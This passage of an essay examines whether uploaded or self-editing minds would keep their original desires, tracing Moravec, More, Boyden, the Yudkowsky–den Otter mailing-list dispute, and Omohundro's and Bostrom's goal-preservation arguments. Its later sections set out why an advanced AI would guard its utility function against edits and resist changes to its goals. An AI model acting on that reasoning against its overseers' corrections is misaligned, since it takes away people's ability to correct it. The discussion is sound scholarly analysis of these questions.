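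In the later steps, Moravec expects uploads to merge memories, skills, attitudes and personalities, first with their own copies and then with other people. He thinks someone else will often have a better version of a given talent, and the temptation to swap will be overwhelming. Eventually, each mind will mostly remember things that happened to others. He presents this cheerfully, but he doesn't suggest that anyone's original desires survive intact.

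Moravec was blunter in an article that circulated on a mailing list in 2000. *Re: Moravec article available* (Hanson, 2000) quotes him as saying that long-run survival requires change in directions one has not chosen, because competitors keep raising the standard. He concluded that it ultimately does not matter whether our machines carry on alone or together with uploaded humans, since the universe would shape both into the same thing. He was therefore optimistic about survival and progress but pessimistic about the stability of desires.

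Hal Finney, another subscriber, thought this too bleak. In *Re: Moravec article available*, Finney (2000) pointed out that some species have hardly changed for hundreds of millions of years and live alongside others less than a million years old. Similarly, minds that refused to change might find a niche, even if they became monuments to themselves. Those that chose to change might end up as unrecognisable as Moravec predicted, but they would have chosen their own path. That would be closer to endorsed change than to value drift, though it would not help the hospital.

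The philosopher Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, had a more detailed theory of what would last. In chapter 3 of *The Diachronic Self* (More, 2014), a doctoral thesis he completed in 1995 and later put online, he argues that values and long-term projects are the parts of a person that matter most over time, and that memories and everyday beliefs matter least.

More separates values from other desires using a thought experiment from the philosopher Stephen White, in which a pill lets a person add, remove, strengthen or weaken any desire they have for its own sake. They can only decide what to change by consulting their other desires, because someone who set all their desires aside would have no basis for choosing. An alcoholic might remove their craving even if it were their strongest desire, because it conflicts with their wishes to be healthy, keep a job and keep their friends.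 The person's values are the desires that remain and that many other desires support. Values also include commitments, which a person wants to honour even if their desire to do so fades, such as an artist's commitment to artistic integrity. White treats commitments as fixed and expects other desires to adjust to them, but More thinks commitments can also give way. For example, someone might abandon a resolution never to lie to friends after it had hurt enough of them.

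An upload with access to its own code would have something very like White's pill, so this argument is about altering. It implies that self-editing would remove isolated cravings and protect desires that many of the person's other desires support. The doctor's wish to cure disease would probably be safe if she also wanted to relieve suffering, respected her colleagues and enjoyed the work. But if her compassion conflicted with her comfort, her ambition and her time with her family, self-editing might remove it, however deeply she felt it. The argument also shows why Szabo's unmotivated upload could not help itself this way, because it would have no desire that could move it to take the pill.

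*The Diachronic Self, chapter 4* considers an operation that the philosopher Raymond Martin imagined. It is quick and painless and makes you stronger, kinder and more intelligent, but the greater the changes, the more of your memory you lose. Martin expected most people to accept, and concluded that they care more about becoming their ideal selves than about continuing to exist. In reply, More argues that values are the core of identity and that nobody's ideal self has values that conflict with their present ones. Someone who values honesty, for example, doesn't want to become a liar. More concludes that most people who accepted the operation would continue to exist.

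This argument is persuasive about a single choice when it is made, but it doesn't guarantee that the operation will do what the patient intended, or rule out a slide like Gandhi's over a hundred operations. More also counts a change as "augmentative", or developmental, if it keeps at least part of an attribute while adding to it or altering it. One of his examples of augmentation with some loss is generosity that becomes more selective in its objects, though the patients whom the doctor no longer selected would not call that development.

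More would not be troubled by the thimble of dye in the Atlantic. He wants most of his present characteristics to survive, but he would like them to make up a smaller share of him the longer he lives. He does care about the direction of change, though. In chapter 3 of *The Diachronic Self*, he compares two futures in which a person keeps 40 per cent of their attributes over several decades. In one they become much more like their ideal, and in the other they decline into someone who would make them shudder. He argues that people would reasonably sacrifice more for the first, although the amount of change is the same. He also distinguishes changes that a person starts, or at least integrates, from changes that others force on them.

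He says that someone who expected to live for an extremely long time might be unable to conceive what they would become or want, except perhaps that they would still hold open-ended values such as self-improvement. The value of self-improvement could survive almost any change, because almost any change could count as serving it. For example, an upload that left medicine for astronomy could sincerely say that it was still improving itself.

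### Building motivation in

All these writers except Szabo assumed that a greatly enhanced mind would want to do something. The neuroengineer Ed Boyden questioned this in *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (MIT Technology Review, 2009). His main subject was machines that design more intelligent machines, but he thought the same difficulties affect human minds. He suggested that a very advanced intelligence might notice that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, decide that inventing a cleverer successor was pointless, and play video games instead. He concluded that whoever builds or amplifies intelligence must also build in motivation, including the motivation to pass this drive on to successors.

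Boyden contrasts the runaway growth of the Singularity with a fixed point, a value that a process returns unchanged. If each generation passes on 90 per cent of its drive to the next, the drive shrinks towards zero, and if each passes on 110 per cent, it grows. Zero is a fixed point in both cases, but only the first process moves towards it. People's desires would be stable in a society that settled at such a point, and Boyden suggests this could happen, with large numbers of people watching videos for ever.

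This argument concerns altered minds, since a faithful copy would be exactly as motivated as the original. Boyden gives two further reasons why drive might fail as intelligence grows. A more intelligent mind can see more options, and some of them will distract it or make the best one harder to find. Motivation can also be hijacked by anything that imitates the satisfaction people seek, as drugs do and e-mail does more mildly. An upload that could edit its own code would be especially vulnerable, because it could give itself the feeling of having cured malaria without curing anyone.

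His example of the dying sun is less convincing. The thought that nothing lasts can undermine a desire to build something permanent, but it is no reason to stop wanting a particular child to recover this week. A doctor who cares about patients for their own sake could know everything about the death of the sun and still keep treating them.

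## The dispute over selfishness and altruism, 1998 to 2004

From 1998 to 2000, members of the Extropians' mailing list argued about whether concern for others would outlast selfishness in a mind that kept raising its own intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught programmer who was still in his teens when the argument began, expected such a mind to reason its way out of most of the desires evolution had given people but to keep a kind of altruism. A subscriber who signed himself den Otter expected the drive to survive to outlast everything else, and he hoped to upload himself early and keep that drive.

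### Why the chocolate would have to go

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, answered several of the commentaries on Vinge that Hanson had collected. He wrote mainly about a "seed AI", a program that understands its own design well enough to rewrite it, but he thought his conclusions applied to people too. He separated arbitrary goals, which a mind has only because evolution or a programmer put them there, from rational goals, which it can support with reasons. He argued that each time a mind rewrites itself, its goals have to fit a new architecture and a new picture of the world. The mind could keep justifying its rational goals, but an arbitrary goal might fade during any one rewrite, and nothing else in the mind would bring it back.

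On this view, a mind that lost a rational goal could work it out again from the reasons for it. But anyone who kept a copy of the earlier mind could restore an arbitrary goal too.

Yudkowsky could not picture the exact level of intelligence at which rational goals became certain to win. He gave an 85 per cent chance that such a level exists, "at least for humanly-designable seed AIs", and thought rational goals were nearly certain to win even if losing remained possible. The 85 per cent therefore does not measure how likely a person's desires are to dissolve.

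He gave no number for people, but he was just as confident about them. Some of his readers expected to keep their goals after the Singularity. He replied that their future selves would enjoy chocolate only if an inconsistent set of evolved desires overrode a superintelligence's goals at every step, so completely that no doubt ever built up. He called these readers "futurian chocolateers" and accused them of wishful thinking. He added that he wouldn't hesitate to lose his own arbitrary goals and had already gone as far in that direction as he could.

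A liking for chocolate can persist without overriding other goals, though. It conflicts with them only when it uses resources they need, and a very capable mind could probably spare the resources for chocolate.

Yudkowsky anticipated a better objection, that people who value their personality would presumably protect it rather than reprogram themselves so thoroughly. He answered that intelligence would remove the wish to protect it. Hope and fear would serve little purpose in a mind that knew how probable everything was, and pain would matter less to someone who knew exactly when it would stop. He thought that emotions influence people's actions only because no other part of the mind does the same work more efficiently. He believed that only fear made people reluctant to change, so the reluctance would disappear with the old fears. He expected this to happen even if engineers preserved the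 personality completely and only added a few neurons to various abilities.

This is plausible for fear. An accurate estimate of the risk might well replace the doctor's dread of a difficult operation. But her wish that a child recover is not an estimate of anything, so a better estimate can't replace it. She could also calmly refuse an alteration because it would leave her patients without a doctor.

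The argument depends on Yudkowsky's claim that "questions of morality are questions of truth". If there are facts about what is worth wanting, a more intelligent mind might discover them as it discovers physics, and then discard its mistaken goals. Without such facts, it would have no mistaken goals to discard. *Singularity Analysis* gives little reason to believe these facts exist, beyond suggesting that the felt quality of pleasure is the most plausible candidate. Yudkowsky also assigned a "moderate probability" to a superintelligence becoming certain that all goals have zero value and then doing nothing.

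Yudkowsky (1998) also did not promise that the surviving goals would be kind. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, written that September, he said he was still sure superintelligent minds would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms.

### Bostrom's reply to Vinge

Nick Bostrom, who later wrote the emulation roadmap with Sandberg, took nearly the opposite view in his own 1998 comment on Vinge. He thought a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, and would not change its most fundamental values afterwards. Its goal might be to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, and its intelligence would not incline it to revolt and pursue something worthier. Yudkowsky considered superintelligences with essentially arbitrary goals only "very slightly plausible".

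Bostrom added that a tendency to revolt was at most a law of human psychology, and that even this was far from clear. He meant to reassure readers about artificial minds, but the remark is much less reassuring about uploads, which start with a human psychology. If people who grow wiser do tend to abandon their original aims, a faithful upload will share that tendency, and only an engineer who understood it could remove it.

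He also predicted that the world after the Singularity would settle into one of a few final states, each the best possible according to some value that influential people held when the first superintelligence appeared. He allowed that the minds in charge might be "us". If they were people who had enhanced themselves, the prediction would work only if their values stayed the same throughout the enhancement.

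### Den Otter's bet on survival

Den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, wrote that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could transcend himself. That September, den Otter said his general goal was infinite existence under the best possible conditions and his motive was enlightened self-interest.

Den Otter's case for keeping selfishness started from evolution. He argued, in a passage that Yudkowsky quoted in July 1999, that humans evolved altruism, bonding and honour because they are weak and have to cooperate. A nearly all-powerful mind would need no allies and would shed these feelings as handicaps. But he held that a mind needs at least a little selfishness to survive, and that survival is the prerequisite for everything else.

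He was not attached to the rest of his character. He said that he was in some ways the opposite of what he had been at two, five or twelve, but still considered himself the same person. "Sooner or later, the monkey-man will have to pass on," he wrote. He asked only to stay conscious and reasonably in control during the change. His plan to live longer for his own sake was therefore the undemanding kind.

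Yudkowsky replied that survival serves most goals but not all. Someone who wants as much human pleasure as possible might sensibly die in a raid on a group that was trying to abolish pleasure. And if a gunman threatened to shoot den Otter unless a brain scan showed that he had suppressed all selfishness, den Otter would have to give up selfishness to survive. Even if survival did serve every goal, it would still be a means. Yudkowsky accused den Otter of treating survival first as a means to most ends, then as a means to all ends, then as an end in itself, and finally as the only end a rational mind could have.

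Den Otter conceded much of this in March 2000, when he called survival "a super-subgoal rather than a supergoal" and admitted that survival for its own sake was rather pointless. The admission defeats his case for selfishness, because survival as a means serves whatever end a mind has. The doctor's upload must survive to cure malaria, just as den Otter's must survive to enjoy itself. Both would keep protecting themselves, so we can't infer from this whose final goal would last longer.

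Den Otter had also undermined his own position a year earlier, in a reply to Michael Lorrey, another subscriber, who had proposed screening candidates for uploading with lie detectors and an oath of office. Den Otter wrote that this would catch only the bad liars. He added that even the most altruistic person could easily turn into a genocidal superintelligence, "and vice versa". If he was right, a thoroughly selfish person could just as easily become benevolent, and he had no grounds for counting on his own selfishness to last.

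His evolutionary argument against altruism is no stronger. In March 2000 Yudkowsky pointed out that people carry out the adaptations evolution gave them and do not pursue evolution's purposes. Altruism may have spread because it helped genes to multiply. But the doctor doesn't care about her patients in order to multiply her genes, so she has no reason to stop when caring no longer has that effect. Yudkowsky compared the mind's abilities to a pocket calculator that grew on a tree, whose origin wouldn't matter as long as it gave the right answers. He also asked why a mind that discarded altruism would keep its urge to eliminate competitors, which also evolved.

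This is one of the best arguments in the exchange, and it counts against Yudkowsky's 1998 position as much as den Otter's. If a desire's origin is no reason to drop it, then we can't condemn a taste for chocolate merely because it evolved.

### Altruism as the default

In July 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that altruism was "the default state of intelligence", whereas selfishness was a more complex emotion that "takes *work*". He said he meant doing what is right and acting on truth, not warm feelings or working for other people's benefit. Den Otter replied that this was common sense and, according to his dictionary, not altruism at all.

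Yudkowsky's fuller version appeared on 1 August. It described a reasoning system that starts with no goals and assumes only that some choices are better than others. He thought this assumption was enough for it to start choosing. The system would have no reason to give itself a special place, he argued, because a goal of the form "X happens" is simpler than "I see X happen", and Occam's Razor favours the simpler one. Power and knowledge would be worth having for any agent that shared the goal, not just for the system itself. He applied this to himself, saying he wouldn't mind if superintelligences exterminated him because they no longer needed him for the goal they shared.

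Occam's Razor is a rule for choosing the simplest of the theories that fit the same evidence, not for choosing what to want. A programmer who starts from nothing might find an impartial goal shorter to write than a selfish one, which could matter for an artificial mind. An upload, however, would be copied from an existing mind. Den Otter's selfishness would be copied along with his memories, however complex both were.

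Success would not have helped the doctor's patients much either. Yudkowsky put the chance that superintelligences would be benevolent towards humans at 50 per cent. A mind altruistic in his sense would do whatever it found to be right, and it might find that children with malaria did not matter.

By the following March, Yudkowsky was claiming less. When den Otter pressed him to explain the logic behind altruism, he answered that it was "at the core, inertia", unless an objective morality turned out to confirm it. He granted that part of his own altruism was evolved, and said that any objective purpose would take precedence over it. Inertia is a more believable ground for stability than logic, because a desire may well persist if nothing acts to change it, but this applies to selfishness as much as to altruism.

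### The symmetry argument

The most interesting argument of the dispute dates from 14 September 1999. Den Otter had written that nobody could ultimately control how an AI developed, and that he would therefore rather join an uploading team. Yudkowsky answered that if any of den Otter's motives could survive the climb to superintelligence, someone could use the same pattern to create a reliably benevolent mind. Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows:

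1. Evolution produced all of den Otter's motives, and selfishness has no special standing among them.
2. If one of these motives survived the climb, something in the way the mind was organised must have protected it.
3. The same organisation could protect benevolence equally well.
4. So if any of den Otter's motives could survive, a reliably benevolent superintelligence is possible.

Den Otter therefore could not hold both that uploading would preserve what he wanted and that no artificial mind could ever deserve trust. Yudkowsky thought den Otter had seen that all emotions were arbitrary, but had stopped halfway and given selfishness a special status. He compared this to a bad answer to one of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's letter puzzles, in which abc changes to abd and the solver must change xyz in the same way. A good answer is wyz, which mirrors the original change at the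 other end of the alphabet. The answer dyz, which Hofstadter said lands with a loud "Thud!", changes the right letter but just copies the d.

Six months later Yudkowsky (2000), in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, put the point as a dilemma. If some force pushes every sufficiently advanced mind towards the same ultimate goal, it will push uploads too, and nobody can do anything about it. If there is no such force, it should be possible to build an artificial mind with "momentum", which carries out its original instructions because it has no reason to do anything else. He proposed using such a mind as a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for civilisation that would let people upload and do as they pleased but stop them from harming one another.

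Den Otter accepted that the same conclusion applied to uploads and artificial minds on this point, answering with the single word "True". His objections concerned the Sysop itself. He argued that an instruction to protect humans would be arbitrary, like a favourite colour, so the Sysop might drop it. Even if there were no objective morality, a simple glitch could make the Sysop drop the instruction.

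The symmetry argument is weak where it assumes that protection works equally well for any motive. Some motives might last because of what they are. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 18 September, den Otter wrote that a superintelligence would have to retain self-preservation, since it must be alive to do things, but would probably modify or drop some of its other emotions. This has some support in Yudkowsky's own rule for designing AI, that an instruction is truly stable only if the rest of the system would regenerate it after someone removed it. Almost any mind with plans would regenerate self-preservation, while kindness would return only if the mind's other desires supported it, much as More argued about values. But the mind would regenerate self-preservation as a means to its other goals. Even a mind that had come to care only about astronomy would do so, and its survival would give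 den Otter nothing he now wants.

Something can also be possible before anyone knows how to do it. Copying takes less understanding than designing, so den Otter's motives might survive because of some feature of his brain that no programmer could identify or rebuild. A simple way round this is to upload somebody less selfish. Yudkowsky had suggested something similar in March 1999. He expected that any organisation able to upload people would choose Lee Daniel Crocker, a subscriber he described as altruistic and respectful of other people's goals, over den Otter. It is then difficult to find a person whose altruism is real and deep, and den Otter was right that lie detectors would not settle whether someone's is.

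With that amendment, a limited form of the argument holds. Apart from the drive simply to keep existing, anything that could keep a selfish upload selfish could also keep an altruistic upload altruistic. Altruism is therefore as reliable a basis for a plan as selfishness, though the argument doesn't establish whether either is reliable.

### What den Otter could still say

Den Otter's best replies appealed to personal continuity and did not try to show that selfishness would last. Yudkowsky had asked whether, if two programs end up in exactly the same state, it matters which began as den Otter and which as Bill Gates. Den Otter said it mattered to him, because there was no connection between himself and Gates and he wanted to feel "the glory of ascension *personally*". In March 2000 he added that survival was also the journey, and that asking him to forget about continuity was like asking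 Yudkowsky to forget about the Singularity. Yudkowsky replied that he would forget about the Singularity if necessary.

The symmetry argument doesn't refute this reply, because den Otter could agree that a benevolent artificial mind was possible and still prefer to become a superintelligence himself. Yudkowsky called the preference a stupid prejudice, but wanting to be present at an event isn't a logical mistake. The reply does, however, depend on den Otter surviving the change. Yudkowsky said that if no trace of den Otter's thoughts, emotions and first motives remained at the end, he would be as dead as if he had shot himself. Whether that is true depends on what makes someone the same person, which neither of them tried to work out.

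Den Otter also answered the charge that emotions are arbitrary. In a post that Yudkowsky quoted in September 1999, he wrote that they may be, but that they are also what gives human life its meaning. Yudkowsky objected that emotions are only part of the mind, and that his own life was as meaningful as den Otter's as long as he kept making choices. Den Otter seems to have the stronger argument. A person's reasons have to end somewhere, and calling an emotion "arbitrary" may mean only that there is no further reason behind it. But this defence applies to every emotion a person cares about, so someone who uses it to protect selfishness has to let the doctor use it to protect her compassion.

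Den Otter's policy for upgrading himself was "Upload, expand, reconsider". He would keep his sense of self until he had much more information, then decide as a superintelligence whether to give it up. Yudkowsky found a flaw in this plan. The anxiety that made den Otter demand proof beyond reasonable doubt might be one of the first things he lost as he upgraded. Yudkowsky reported that in his own attempts to retrain his mind, the more he practised altering himself, the less anxious he became about altering other things. By the time den Otter reconsidered, he would no longer be the cautious person who had made the plan. Like Gandhi at the sixth pill, he would apply whatever standards the earlier changes had left him.

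### The odds

The two also argued about probabilities. In July 1999 Yudkowsky put den Otter's chance of being among the first six people to upload at one in a billion, or 1 per cent on an extremely optimistic view. He put the chance that AI would be benevolent at 10 per cent on an extremely pessimistic view, which still made AI the better bet by a factor of ten. Den Otter asked whether anyone would step into a machine that killed its users nine times out of ten.

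Yudkowsky also objected to uploading because it would take too long. He expected dangerous nanotechnology around 2015, AI around 2020 and uploading around 2040, and he was reluctant to give up AI for a technology that would arrive 20 years later. By 2026 there had been no nanotechnological war and no human had been uploaded. Superintelligent AI did not arrive around 2020, but Yudkowsky was right that AI would get far ahead of uploading.

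By March 2000 the figures were 30 per cent for the Sysop and 0.1 per cent for uploading, and den Otter asked where they came from. "30% I pulled out of thin air," Yudkowsky replied. He derived the 0.1 per cent by assuming that den Otter would upload as one of a group of a thousand, that the uploads would fight until only one remained, and that each had the same chance of winning.

Den Otter answered that if the 30 per cent had no basis, the true figure might be less than 0.1 per cent, and that 0.1 per cent control over a situation was better than none. Having some control is better if everything else is equal, but here it wasn't. A nervous flyer who drives across a continent instead has far more control but a greater chance of dying on the way. Yudkowsky similarly argued that control was only a subgoal of survival, and that den Otter was pursuing it at the expense of survival.

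When challenged about the 30 per cent, Yudkowsky defended a range of 10 to 70 per cent. He thought a higher figure was unjustifiable because so much was unknowable, and because of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has seen any sign of older civilisations or their machines. (The writer Charlie Stross had already suggested on the list that a Singularity elsewhere might be too far away for its light to have reached us.) Yudkowsky argued that a figure below 10 per cent would require someone to be more than 90 per cent sure either that superintelligent minds discover hostile goals of their own or that nobody can give them stable ones, and that no one knew enough to be that sure.

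The arithmetic behind the lower limit is wrong. If someone gives a 30 per cent chance that superintelligent minds discover no hostile goals, and a 30 per cent chance that, in that case, programmers can give them stable goals, the Sysop's chance is 9 per cent, although this person is only 70 per cent sure of each obstacle. Every further condition, such as finishing before a rival does, lowers the Sysop's chance again. The range may have come from Yudkowsky's moods. In August 1999 he had written that he put the chance that superintelligences would be benevolent at 30 per cent on some days, 10 per cent on others and 70 per cent on still others.

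In January 2000, den Otter admitted that he thought the chance of extinction by AI was much greater than the 50 per cent he had been using in the discussion, and that he had chosen the lower figure because it was less controversial. When Yudkowsky offered 10 to 70 per cent, den Otter called it "reasonable enough" and then claimed the same range for uploads, arguing that rational superintelligences would deter one another as nuclear powers do. Yudkowsky allowed a 20 to 40 per cent chance that such a standoff could last once it existed, but he saw no way for a group of uploads to reach it, since the first to rewrite its own code would leave the others behind.

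These odds mostly leave out whether desires last. The 0.1 per cent is den Otter's chance of winning a fight, assuming the winner would still be recognisably den Otter. If his motives had only an even chance of surviving enhancement, the figure should be 0.05 per cent. On Yudkowsky's 1998 view, it should have been close to zero, whoever won.

Yudkowsky had moved a long way by the time of this exchange. In 1998 he was nearly certain that arbitrary goals would lose. Now, to defend his 10 per cent, he had to argue that nobody could be 90 per cent sure of such a thing.

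### Minds that evolution did not build for editing

Yudkowsky also distrusted uploading for a reason that didn't depend on objective morality. He thought human minds were especially bad at surviving changes to their own design. In March 1999 he said he would trust Elisson, the AI described in his design document *Coding a Transhuman AI*, over himself, because he would trust no mind unless he could see its source code. That July he said this held even from a strictly selfish standpoint. He argued that human minds were messy, that evolution had never prepared them for a change of architecture, and that their risk of "destructive insanity" was far higher than that of a clean artificial design.

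Yudkowsky's most telling example was anosognosia. Damage to the right side of the brain can paralyse a person's left arm or leg and leave them unaware of it. He described how such patients explain away their failure to move the limb and become angry with anyone who contradicts them. "It could happen to *you*," he told den Otter, and asked whether he trusted himself to survive uploading and upgrading without going haywire. He suspected that people trust their own judgement partly because doing so was an advantage in ancestral politics, and partly because they have never read about brain damage.

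The example of anosognosia matters because so much of the checking would depend on asking the upload how it felt. An enhancement that destroyed the doctor's concern for patients might also damage her ability to notice the loss. She would then sincerely assure the hospital that nothing was wrong, and find good reasons for the empty clinic. But people with anosognosia fail to notice that they have lost an ability. Their condition is good evidence that a changed mind can be wrong about itself, but it is no evidence that desires are fragile, because they still want to move their arms.

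The rest of Yudkowsky's evidence came from his own life. He had spent years examining his motives using cognitive science, and warned den Otter that doing the same would leave his personality looking "like something that went through a shredder". He thought a person could build new motives to replace the old if the changes came slowly, but that several changes at once carried a serious risk of insanity or of a piece of circular reasoning getting stuck in the mind. He did not know what would happen to someone who gained complete control over their emotions before starting to raise their intelligence. The distinction between slow and fast change is sensible, but it rests on one young man's account of himself, and he warned in the same message that such accounts can't be trusted.

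His confidence in the alternative had even less support. No seed AI existed, so he was comparing the known faults of human brains with the intended virtues of a design. Den Otter objected at the time that an AI would begin as a flawed human creation and deserved no more trust than its programmers. Each had found a real weakness in the other's plan. A designer can prepare a mind for editing, which evolution did not do, but can also leave out traits that evolution supplied, such as concern for other people. An uploaded doctor would at least start with that concern.

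Yudkowsky and den Otter came close to a deal in December 1999. Yudkowsky had offered to write an AI that would only upload den Otter's group and keep its members level with one another. Den Otter thought Yudkowsky could hide almost anything in the source code, but decided he could probably trust him more than most people, and called the idea an elegant compromise. By accepting it, den Otter was relying on an artificial mind to keep the purpose its maker gave it, which he had said no one should do.

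### Yudkowsky changes his mind

The last long message of the exchange, in March 2000, contains the beginnings of a different theory. Den Otter argued that a superintelligence would be able to change its final goals, since even humans can do so "just like that". Yudkowsky asked why it would. He argued that a system turns itself into a different system only if the existing system judges this to be a good idea, and that the new system's approval comes too late to affect the decision. He was explaining why an AI whose goal was to protect people would not redesign itself to pursue pleasure.

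The principle also applies to a liking for chocolate. A mind that likes chocolate has to use its present likes and dislikes to decide whether its successor should like it too, and intelligence alone gives it no reason to decide against it. In 1998 Yudkowsky had expected intelligence to provide that reason. In March 2000 he still thought it would if an objective morality existed, because false goals would then disappear from any mind that reflected the world accurately. If no objective morality existed, his principle implied that evolved desires were much more likely to survive than he had once claimed.

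Yudkowsky no longer relied on intelligence to produce benevolence in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length design published by the institute he had helped found in 2000. The designers had to build benevolence in, and the AI had to want to keep it each time it rewrote itself. Such an AI would regard becoming less benevolent as a harm to avoid. By the symmetry argument, an uploaded altruist could resist losing her altruism for the same reason, although she would have to do so with a brain that nobody had designed for that purpose.

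*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) moved further from the 1998 view. In it, Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should take its aims from what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Reason still played a large part, but the proposal applied it to evolved, arbitrary human desires, including the desire for chocolate, rather than using it to find an independent goal to replace them.

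Yudkowsky disowned the early view outright in a series of essays on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth" describes how he had persuaded himself that a sufficiently intelligent mind would find out what was right and do it. In "No Universally Compelling Arguments" he maintained that no argument, however good, would persuade every possible mind. If so, nothing leads all advanced minds to the same goal, and one half of the dilemma he had put to den Otter no longer holds. In a harsher essay, "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", he acknowledged that the AI he once meant to build could have killed everyone.

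On the later view, a mind's final goals, whether selfish or kind, do not disappear just because it becomes more intelligent. This did not vindicate den Otter, who had expected altruism to disappear and selfishness to remain.

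## Whether a mind that can edit itself would keep its goals

By March 2000 Yudkowsky held that a mind changes its final goals only if its existing goals favour the change. Later writers built on this idea to predict that an intelligent agent will usually try to keep its final goals, because keeping them makes them more likely to be achieved. If this effort, known as goal preservation, is as common as they expected, the doctor could rely on her upload to defend its wish to cure disease. But the prediction is about idealised agents, and she may not be much like them.

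### The comparison an agent makes

Suppose an engineer offers the doctor's upload an edit that would replace its wish to cure disease with a love of astronomy. Let U measure how good an outcome is by the upload's present desires, and V how good it would be by the new ones. The upload should decline if

E[U | decline] > E[U | accept].

E is the expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. U appears on both sides because the upload can judge only by its present desires. V matters only because it affects what the edited upload would do.

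Suppose an upload that wants to cure diseases is offered an edit that would make it an astronomer who wants to find comets. If it declines, it expects to cure ten diseases a century. If it accepts, it expects to find fifty comets a century and cure one disease by luck. Its current utility function, U, gives one point for each disease cured and nothing for comets, so declining scores 10, accepting scores 1, and the upload declines. The astronomer's utility function, V, gives one point for each comet found and nothing for diseases. The astronomer would score the edit at 50 and be delighted with it, but too late to affect the decision.

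The same comparison can favour a risky edit. Suppose another edit would triple the upload's research ability but has a 10 per cent chance of turning it into the astronomer. Accepting scores 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 1 = 27.1, compared with 10 for refusing, and the upload should accept the edit at any risk below about 69 per cent. As long as there were enough diseases left to cure, it should also accept further edits on the same terms. After ten such edits, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of still wanting to cure disease. An agent can therefore lose its goal by pursuing it rationally. A hospital that needed a modest but reliable supply of cures would want the upload to stop much earlier.

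Whether a mind would keep a desire also depends on what the desire is about. If the doctor plays the piano only because she enjoys it, an edit that made her enjoy chess just as much would be no loss by her present standards. Goal preservation does little to protect such hobbies. It does much more to protect her wish that patients recover, because turning herself into a contented astronomer would not help them.

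### Omohundro's argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would protect its goals. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of his 2008 talk, includes a step in the argument that comes before any comparison of utilities.

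A change to a mind's own software affects everything the mind does afterwards, so the benefits of a better algorithm and the damage from a small error in its goals both last for ever. A system that can foresee this will study itself closely before it edits anything. It will also realise that its later versions will edit themselves, and that they can serve its present goals only if those goals are clear. If its builders hid the goals in complicated code, it will have to work out what they are.

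The system will then try to make its goals consistent. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who could keep driving in circles without ending up anywhere better. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that wants to avoid all such waste must behave as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Markets and natural selection select against only the inconsistencies that competitors are already exploiting, whereas a mind that can inspect itself can look for all of them in advance. Omohundro therefore expected self-improving systems to write their goals down as an explicit utility function and then guard it, because otherwise a chance mutation or an arsonist's suggestion might lead a mind that loved books to start burning them.

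*Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), from Omohundro's website, describes the utility function as a system's most precious part. It predicts that systems will store their data redundantly, with error detection, and spread it across several places. An upload could protect its desires in the same way if it knew which data encoded them.

*AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, separates the weak claim that an AI could end up with these drives from the strong claim that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence in Omohundro's paper for the weak claim. The doctor's plan needs something like the strong claim to be true of a human mind, in which boredom, grief or curiosity might counteract the drive.

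### Bostrom's version and the exceptions

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls the same tendency "goal-content integrity" and derives it without assuming that the agent has tidied up its goals. An agent is more likely to act on its present final goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. The argument doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent will change whenever it learns something relevant.

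This reason is weaker when achieving the goal depends less on this particular agent. If a hundred identical copies of the doctor are working on malaria and one switches to astronomy, the project loses only about 1 per cent of its effort.

Bostrom considered goal preservation more fundamental than survival, at least for software. An upload that could hand its work to a copy with the same goals might not mind being deleted, but it would mind continuing with different goals. Den Otter had ranked survival above goal preservation. Bostrom's explanation for why humans put survival first is that it is usually one of our final goals.

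Both writers allowed exceptions. Omohundro's first is a utility function that refers to itself. A system whose goal is for its stored utility function to equal zero for as long as possible should rewrite that function. Omohundro considered this very obscure and probably not something anyone would want to design. Bostrom's example is an agent that may want to become the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion. Many people have wishes like this, so the kind of goal Omohundro treated as a curiosity is quite normal in humans.

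A second exception is that an agent may delete part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of storage and will probably never make a difference. Omohundro thought this unlikely to matter. But an upload that had dealt only with other uploads for five hundred years might delete its concern for biological humans to save memory, and then be unmoved if some of them later asked it for help.

An agent may also change its goals to influence others. Omohundro credited Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that gives itself a desire to retaliate, even when retaliating would harm it, and lets its enemies see the change so that they leave it alone. Bostrom suggested that an agent that partners would otherwise distrust could adopt the final goal of honouring its commitments and let them verify that it had done so. This exception could help the hospital, because the upload might win its contract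 by making itself want to do a thousand years of research. But a desire adopted to influence others is still real, so the wish to retaliate would remain after the enemies had gone.

Bostrom added that other people may have preferences about an agent's goals, and that the agent may want to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. The doctor's family might ask her to care less about work, and she might agree for their sake. Bostrom also mentioned agents that treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents will choose. Such an agent might make itself altruistic because doing so would be evidence that the others had done the same. He noted, however, that it could get the same result by acting altruistically without changing its goals.

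### Whether people fit the premises

People don't have an explicit utility function. Bostrom noted that we often seem happy to let our final goals drift, and suggested that this may be because we don't know exactly what those goals are. Someone who decides after twenty years that she never really cared about prestige may have corrected a belief about her goals without changing the goals themselves.

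But people also change their goals knowingly. Bostrom gives the example of someone who may not like children but decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. He offered several explanations, such as that the person already wants to be someone who cares about another in this way, or wants the experience and social role of a parent, which bring the change of goals with them. These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory hard to test. If we can explain any willing change as serving some deeper goal, goal preservation is little help in predicting which of the doctor's ordinary desires will last.

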